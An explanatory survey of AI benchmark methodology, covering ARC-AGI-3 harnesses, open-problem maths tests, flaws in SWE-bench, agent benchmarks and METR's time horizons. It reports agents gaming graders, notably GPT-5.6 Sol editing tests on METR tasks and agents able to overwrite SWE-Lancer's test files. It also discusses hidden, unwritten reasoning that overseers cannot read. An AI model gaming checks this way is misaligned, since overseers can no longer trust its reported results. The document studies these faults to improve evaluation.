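### Is the score the model's or the system's?

The two scores that ARC Prize published for Astra on the same day, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, came from different settings. The comparison at equal reasoning effort looks like this:

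| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web concluded that the famous number came from the harness, not the model. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

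OpenAI explained such gaps differently when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. The Standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. On this view, the Standard harness tests a model with part of its memory missing, and the adapter restores normal conditions.

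ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness contains all the information needed to solve the games, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage with its own notes.

ARC Prize's older objection to harnesses was that people can build their own intelligence into them. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The objection applies only weakly to OpenAI's adapter, which contains no advice about games. The adapter alone cannot explain Astra's result either, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, and that was on the easier public games. Astra is clearly a much better player than its predecessor, and it also depends heavily on its memory.

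It seems fair to use the 99.9% score to judge whether an existing AI system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people, since people also keep their memories during the test. The 62.7% score does not measure the model alone either, because using a harness that discards reasoning is also a design choice, which may hurt some companies' models more than others. Both scores could reflect training on large numbers of similar games, which ARC Prize has tried to discourage but cannot fully detect.

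The form of the input may matter too. People see a picture, while models in these tests usually receive a table of numbers. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in both forms. The model completed the level in 12 to 24 actions with an image but failed after 200 to 300 with numbers. This was a single trial by an independent researcher. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues instead that perception does not hold models back, and cites the success of the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process the grids with its own code, which may have made up for poor perception.

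### Problems that nobody has solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, all of which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that the choice is personal, and seven of the problems concern a single favourite topic of his.

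Without an answer key, test-makers need another way to recognise a correct solution. Some benchmarks ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems do not have that form, and the checking programs can be faulty. In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems from an earlier set because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. The First Proof project relied on human referees instead, and needed thirty to review 39 submissions.

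FrontierMath Erdős requires the model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the original statement, adds no assumptions and changes no definitions, and it re-checks the whole proof in isolation. These checks prevent a persuasive but flawed argument from passing. The remaining weak point is the translation of each conjecture into Lean. Bloom reviewed the 18 translations made by an automated system, and the other 50 came from a public library.

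Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In one of its solutions, Astra proved that as a set of numbers grows, the number of different primes dividing the sums of pairs from the set must grow faster than the logarithm of the set's size.

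The budget affects the result. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but this did not count because it cost $405, more than the $300 allowed. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, it solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved two of those five in only one of three attempts. The official 3% therefore describes what Astra does in one try for $300, and it can solve more with more money and more tries.

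Solving an open problem is strong evidence of reasoning, but not necessarily of a new idea, since a new combination of old techniques can be enough. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have had no idea how to proceed, or it may have found a sound argument but reached its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if it relied on known results that nobody had yet translated.

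Open problems also get solved, and later models may read the solutions in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will be ones that earlier systems and mathematicians could not solve, so a later model may score a lower percentage without being weaker.

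## Tests of coding and computer use

A computer can check every line of a proof written in Lean, but most software can't be checked this completely because nobody has written down everything it should do. Test-makers instead run the repaired program on some examples and compare the results with the expected ones. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code, report faults as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests".

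### One SWE-bench item from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

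One of them comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation for other software. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a setting called `napoleon_use_param` was on. The user pointed to the suspected code and gave an example that reproduced the fault.

The model must read the issue and write a patch, a list of lines to delete and add. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once. In this trial, the researchers gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such tasks, only the files that the human repair had changed, which made the whole input 1,558 lines long.

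SWE-Llama found the right function, but its patch formatted the heading as if the setting were always on. The human repair checks the setting and formats the heading accordingly. The grader applied SWE-Llama's patch and ran tests the model had never seen. One test generated documentation with the setting off and compared it with the correct text. The two differed, so SWE-Llama failed the item and got no credit for finding the right function.

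To pass an item, a patch must pass the tests that failed before the human repair and a second group of tests, typically about 50, that check whether the rest of the project still works. Failing the Sphinx patch was fair, because it would have spoiled the documentation of everyone who had the setting off. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

### Sound patches that fail and bad patches that pass

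The programmers who wrote the tests used in SWE-bench wanted to check a change they had just made, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. A user noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on in a discussion that the model cannot see. A patch that made the setting work would fail the test.

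Tests can also be too lenient. One task, from the charting library seaborn, is to write a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The original test covers only the case where both the *x* and *y* values have gaps. One system's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed, although it fails whenever only *x* has a gap. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this flaw by having a language model write extra tests.

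In another item, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points for having imaginary coordinates, but only when the user had turned off automatic evaluation. An AI system called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever automatic evaluation was off. This removed the false error and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

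In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) estimated how often SWE-bench accepts incorrect patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests on patches from three AI systems, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare the accepted patches with the human repairs, and these tests found differences in 29.6% of cases. Many of the differences were harmless. Of 77 such patches they examined by hand, 22 were certainly wrong. They concluded that about 11% of accepted patches are incorrect, which inflates the systems' scores by around six percentage points. The 11% estimate depends heavily on those 22 patches, but the 7.8% is a direct count and would be a serious fault by itself. These figures do not measure whether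 a project's maintainers would accept the remaining patches.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first tried to repair the benchmark in 2024. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers read each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of those reviewed. OpenAI took 500 of the rest and called them SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had probably understated the model's ability.

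The harness mattered even more. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench in an early harness and 28.3% in a later one.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each of them. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

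- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. For example, a test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name crashes the test.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and the model saw only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.
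- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 struggled with, and faulty tasks are more common among those that models fail. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible and all the others fair, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have had almost no room to improve. Auditing only tasks that o3 struggled with also made OpenAI unlikely to find tests that accept bad patches. Yu and colleagues had found such tests in 26 of the 500 tasks.

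GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. When a faulty test accepts only one arbitrary name, a model that has seen the answer has a large advantage over one that is merely good at programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

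### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the public set) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two counts are not fully independent. The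 real number could be higher, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny.

These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. With the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Some of those tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution, a fault that the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

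OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a stake in how the benchmarks are judged. But it published examples that anyone can check, and outside researchers had found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. It now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This seems right, although it gives up SWE-bench's main attraction, a cheap and nearly endless supply of real problems.

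### Grading the final state of a computer

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent (a model that can take actions) can use typed commands to do things like compile a program or repair a broken system. It has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each has an instruction, a sealed copy of a computer system, a set of tests and a sample solution that shows the task is possible. When the agent signals that it has finished, the grader runs the tests on the system as the agent left it, and all of them have to pass.

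The agent can therefore use any method that leaves the computer in the right state, but the test writer has to foresee every acceptable final state. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' routine work.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, applies the same idea to 108 longer jobs that involve a screen, a mouse and ordinary applications. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guide, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, and get an employee number from an old claim. A new email may arrive midway and change what it should do. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, played by a language model. The benchmark's makers host their own copies of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so they can control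 the starting state and inspect the final one.

The grader compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Programs do most of the checking. Language models judge things like the tone of an email, and their judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people tried each task before release, and the makers searched for ways to get credit without doing the work. In their example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and an agent could pass with a driving route if the grader checked only the stops along the way.

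An agent can also do everything the user asked and cause damage in the process. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site and published a secret access key along with it. The benchmark includes separate safety checks for some tasks.

### Full credit and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Each task gets a mark *s* between 0 and 1, according to the checkpoints the agent satisfied. For *N* tasks:

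partial-credit score = 100 × (sum of the marks) / *N*

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) / *N*

An agent that scores 0.9 out of 1 on every task has a partial-credit score of 90% and a full-completion score of zero. An agent that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50% on both measures. The first agent can do more of the work, but only the second completes any tasks, such as filing an expense claim.

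In the benchmark's first published results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial credit. It therefore earned an average of about 43% on the tasks it did not finish. The choice of score can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but well behind on full completion (13.0% against 18.2%).

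OpenAI has reported a partial-credit score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The comparable earlier score is 54.8%, so the improvement is about 18 points. The earlier 20.6% is a full-completion score, so comparing 72.6% with it would wrongly suggest that the success rate had more than tripled. Calculating the new full-completion score would require the marks for each task. It could in principle be anything from zero, if every task earned a mark near 0.73, to 72.6%, if every task earned either full marks or none.

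Even two partial-credit scores may come from different tests. *RSIAgent* (2026) used the benchmark's August release and only the 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108 tasks in the June release, but its agent could type commands as well as use the screen. It also used a different language model to play the user and judge the open-ended checkpoints. Scores are comparable only if they are of the same kind and come from the same release, tasks, harness and judge.

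### A checklist for graders

Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues collected such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist sets two main conditions for a sound test of an agent. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. The scikit-learn item fails the first condition, because even an excellent programmer could not guess the wording of the warning, and the seaborn item fails the second. A third part of the checklist covers honest reporting, including statistical uncertainty and known flaws.

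The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The earlier case of the customer-service agent that passed by doing nothing comes from this review. Others were:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent could overwrite the test files, although they were in a password-protected archive | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
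| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looked for a certain command in a log and did not check that it had run | About 33 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepted correct answers buried in irrelevant text, and some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
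| OSWorld, first version | Live websites had changed since the test-makers wrote the grader, breaking 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |

The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, since all were popular and had public code, and the size of each error depends on the agent. For example, an agent that attempted the tasks as intended would not have overwritten SWE-Lancer's tests. But most of these faults were easy to find. A benchmark developer can run an agent that does nothing, run one that lists every possible answer, and confirm that a known good solution passes.

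Some newer benchmarks have adopted these precautions. OSWorld 2.0 no longer depends on live websites for its main services. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark of scientific research, goes through the checklist in an appendix. The benchmark keeps the final test data away from the agent being tested and has a separate agent compute the scores, but the paper reports that it lacks a human baseline. A checklist cannot replace careful work on each item. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though three developers had approved every task.

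### One success or success every time

Agents are erratic, and the same agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success in all *k* attempts = *p*^*k*

Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k. Testers never know *p* exactly. They know only that the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, so they calculate what would happen if they picked *k* of those runs at random. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates are:

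at least one success: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

all successes: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and *k* = 3, a report could give its score as about 71% or about 0.8%, depending on whether it estimates the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds or the chance that all three do. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. In 35 of them, all three runs are failures, so the other 85 contain at least one success, and the first estimate is 85/120. Only one choice consists of the three successes, so the second estimate is 1/120.

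Putting *p* = 0.3 into the simpler formulas gives 66% and 2.7%. On average, these formulas underestimate the chance of at least one success and overestimate the chance of succeeding every time. The better estimates are still imprecise with only ten runs. One more success would have raised the 0.8% to 3.3%, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the estimate for each task and then average the results, which can distinguish between agents with the same ordinary score. Suppose one agent always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second agent has a 30% chance of solving each task. Both have an ordinary score of 30%. With three attempts per task, the first agent scores 30% both for at least one success and for success every time, while the second scores 66% and 2.7%. The first would be far easier to work with, since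 its user could learn which tasks to give it. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports its Terminal-Bench results from a single run per task, which cannot distinguish between the two.

The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is a useful measure for programmers who can discard bad attempts and for testers looking for dangerous abilities. It overstates how useful an agent is when the user can't tell which of three attempts at an expense claim is correct. For an agent left unattended with refunds or bank transfers, the more useful measure is the chance that it succeeds in all *k* attempts, with *k* close to the number of jobs it will do between checks.

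Repeated attempts also magnify a grader's mistakes. If a grader accepts 5% of bad answers at random, an agent that can't do the task at all will pass at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. If the grader rejects 5% of good answers at random, an agent that always solves the task will pass all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

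## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

A pass rate is hard to interpret unless you know how hard the tasks were. An agent that solves 60% of a benchmark might be correcting spelling mistakes or writing whole programs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, therefore rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and rates an agent by the length of task it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

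Task length is a reasonable stand-in for autonomy because agents often have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, describes this pattern and reports that the time a human expert takes on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

### From task times to a time horizon

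METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. Some tasks have no reliable human times, and for these METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
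3. Choose a harness using a small separate set of tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve, to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the 50% horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, then:

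chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. An 80% chance of success requires (70 / 720)^*k* to equal 1/4, so *k* is about 0.59. The curve then predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

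Because the curve is shallow, the horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 19 seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

One horizon can also rise without the other. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Someone who wanted to leave an agent unattended on short jobs would have gained little from upgrading.

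### What the number does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals the next fault.

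A two-hour horizon also doesn't show which two-hour tasks the agent can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. A two-hour task is one that might take a freelancer or a new employee two hours, though someone who knew the project could be much quicker. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that a program cannot score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

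### Two suites and several doubling times

The first suite had 170 tasks. On it, the horizon of the leading model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Many of the changes fixed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The estimates for individual models moved, some of them a lot:

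| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, first suite (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

METR switched testing software at the same time, but this explains little of the change in time horizons. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

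To find a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon in the right-hand column grew 61-fold, which is almost six doublings in 29 months, or roughly one every 4.9 months. METR's fit to all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The same fit on the first suite gave 165 days. The line is steeper on the new suite because older models scored lower on it and newer models scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

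The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting date. Time Horizon 1.1 gives 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 (using the first suite's estimates for the oldest models). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A year later, the horizon would be 44 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 83 hours with 131 days, and 206 hours with 89 days.

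In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it applied regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the table predate the correction.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, describes the new suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives that model's 80% horizon as four hours. If its curve were as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon would be about 41 hours, well beyond what the suite can measure.

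A METR staff member anticipated this in March, writing in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that agents would probably have a horizon of over 100 hours on this kind of software task by the end of the year, but that colleagues might struggle to build tasks long enough to show it.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used an expanded task suite to evaluate public models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), others are more open-ended, including a few that depend on judgement, at which models did worse than at coding. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.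 The reported doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), between the 89 and 131 days from Time Horizon 1.1. METR now calculates a second index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

### Too few long tasks

To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of 16 hours or more. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of those five, then more than a third of the time it would solve either at most one or at least four. Chance alone could therefore make it look weak or close to mastering the suite.

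The intervals are correspondingly wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so its results did little to limit how high the estimate could go. The estimate was double the previous record, set two months earlier, but Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether progress had really accelerated. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

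METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. This is understandable, because several skilled people would each have to spend a day or more on a task, and some would fail. But it means the top of the scale depends largely on guesses about how long people would take. The intervals do not include this uncertainty, because METR treats each task's length as known.

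### How much the human times matter

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous forum writer, repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), treating the human completion times as uncertain. This widened the uncertainty intervals around the models' time horizons by 14%. METR averages only the successful attempts, but people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Including failed attempts increased the estimated task lengths and raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

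The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If the true horizons of three successive models are one, two and four hours, and METR's task times are all 2.3 times too long, METR will report 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double each time.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people but lacks the data to check. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the real horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

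METR thinks its times probably overstate how long professionals would take, because the people it hires lack the background that professionals have in their everyday jobs. Naam estimates that the gap is up to tenfold for an expert in the particular field. The two biases work in opposite directions. Whose time is the right comparison depends on whom a company wants to replace, such as a freelancer or its own senior engineer.

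In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects METR's method entirely and concludes that its chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks lack features of real work. Almost none involve other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

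His criticism of the tasks is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of an employee's work, and METR also warns against that assumption. The biased sample matters less for the trend, because ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed so little. Repeating the same kind of test on successive models can show that they are improving quickly at self-contained technical tasks, but not how many jobs they can do.

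A more fundamental statistical objection concerns METR's scale, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and re-analyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system together, and lets the effect of each doubling on difficulty vary to fit the data.

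Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, though elsewhere the relation between difficulty and task length was close to METR's straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour. The growth in horizons over that period probably overstates the improvement in ability, and the later doublings were harder to achieve.

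### When the model cheats

Some agents satisfy the grader without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests. How METR scores these runs hardly affected the results for most models, but it made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. A third way of scoring these runs gives 71 hours.

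The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress.

For an employer, 11.3 hours is the sensible figure, since a faked result is useless. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The cheating also matters to someone worried about an agent escaping supervision, since finding a hole in the grader takes some of the skills needed to find a hole in other safeguards. The best remedy is to close the shortcuts and run the tasks again, but this is slow with tasks this long.

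### Answering without written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. A variant of the time horizon measures how hard the questions are that a model can answer without written reasoning. This matters for safety because developers read that reasoning to check what a model is planning, and they cannot read what it works out silently.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model without chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer immediately, with no planning or checking, and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning. They used 37 existing benchmarks, from arithmetic and chess puzzles to programming contests, and estimated how long people take to answer the questions. GPT-5.5 had scored a 50% horizon of 3.0 minutes on the suite's short-answer questions, with an interval from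 under a minute to about an hour.

Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few failures to fit the curve well. On the short-answer questions, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

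A reader of the post asked what justified the zeros, since the fitted curve had not predicted them. The researchers replied that a model which solves only 31% of sudoku puzzles without written reasoning is unlikely to solve problems that take a person days. That is plausible, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to add. Adding one at 32 hours gives a typical estimate of 1.6 hours, while adding 20 that start at one hour gives 13 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results.

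The researchers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. They mention that the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using mathematics alone. *Think Fast*, an earlier paper by the same team, predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 is easier to establish than its time horizon, because measuring the improvement doesn't require imaginary benchmarks. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra had a different prompt and one attempt per question instead of eight, but these differences are unlikely to account for gains of this size.

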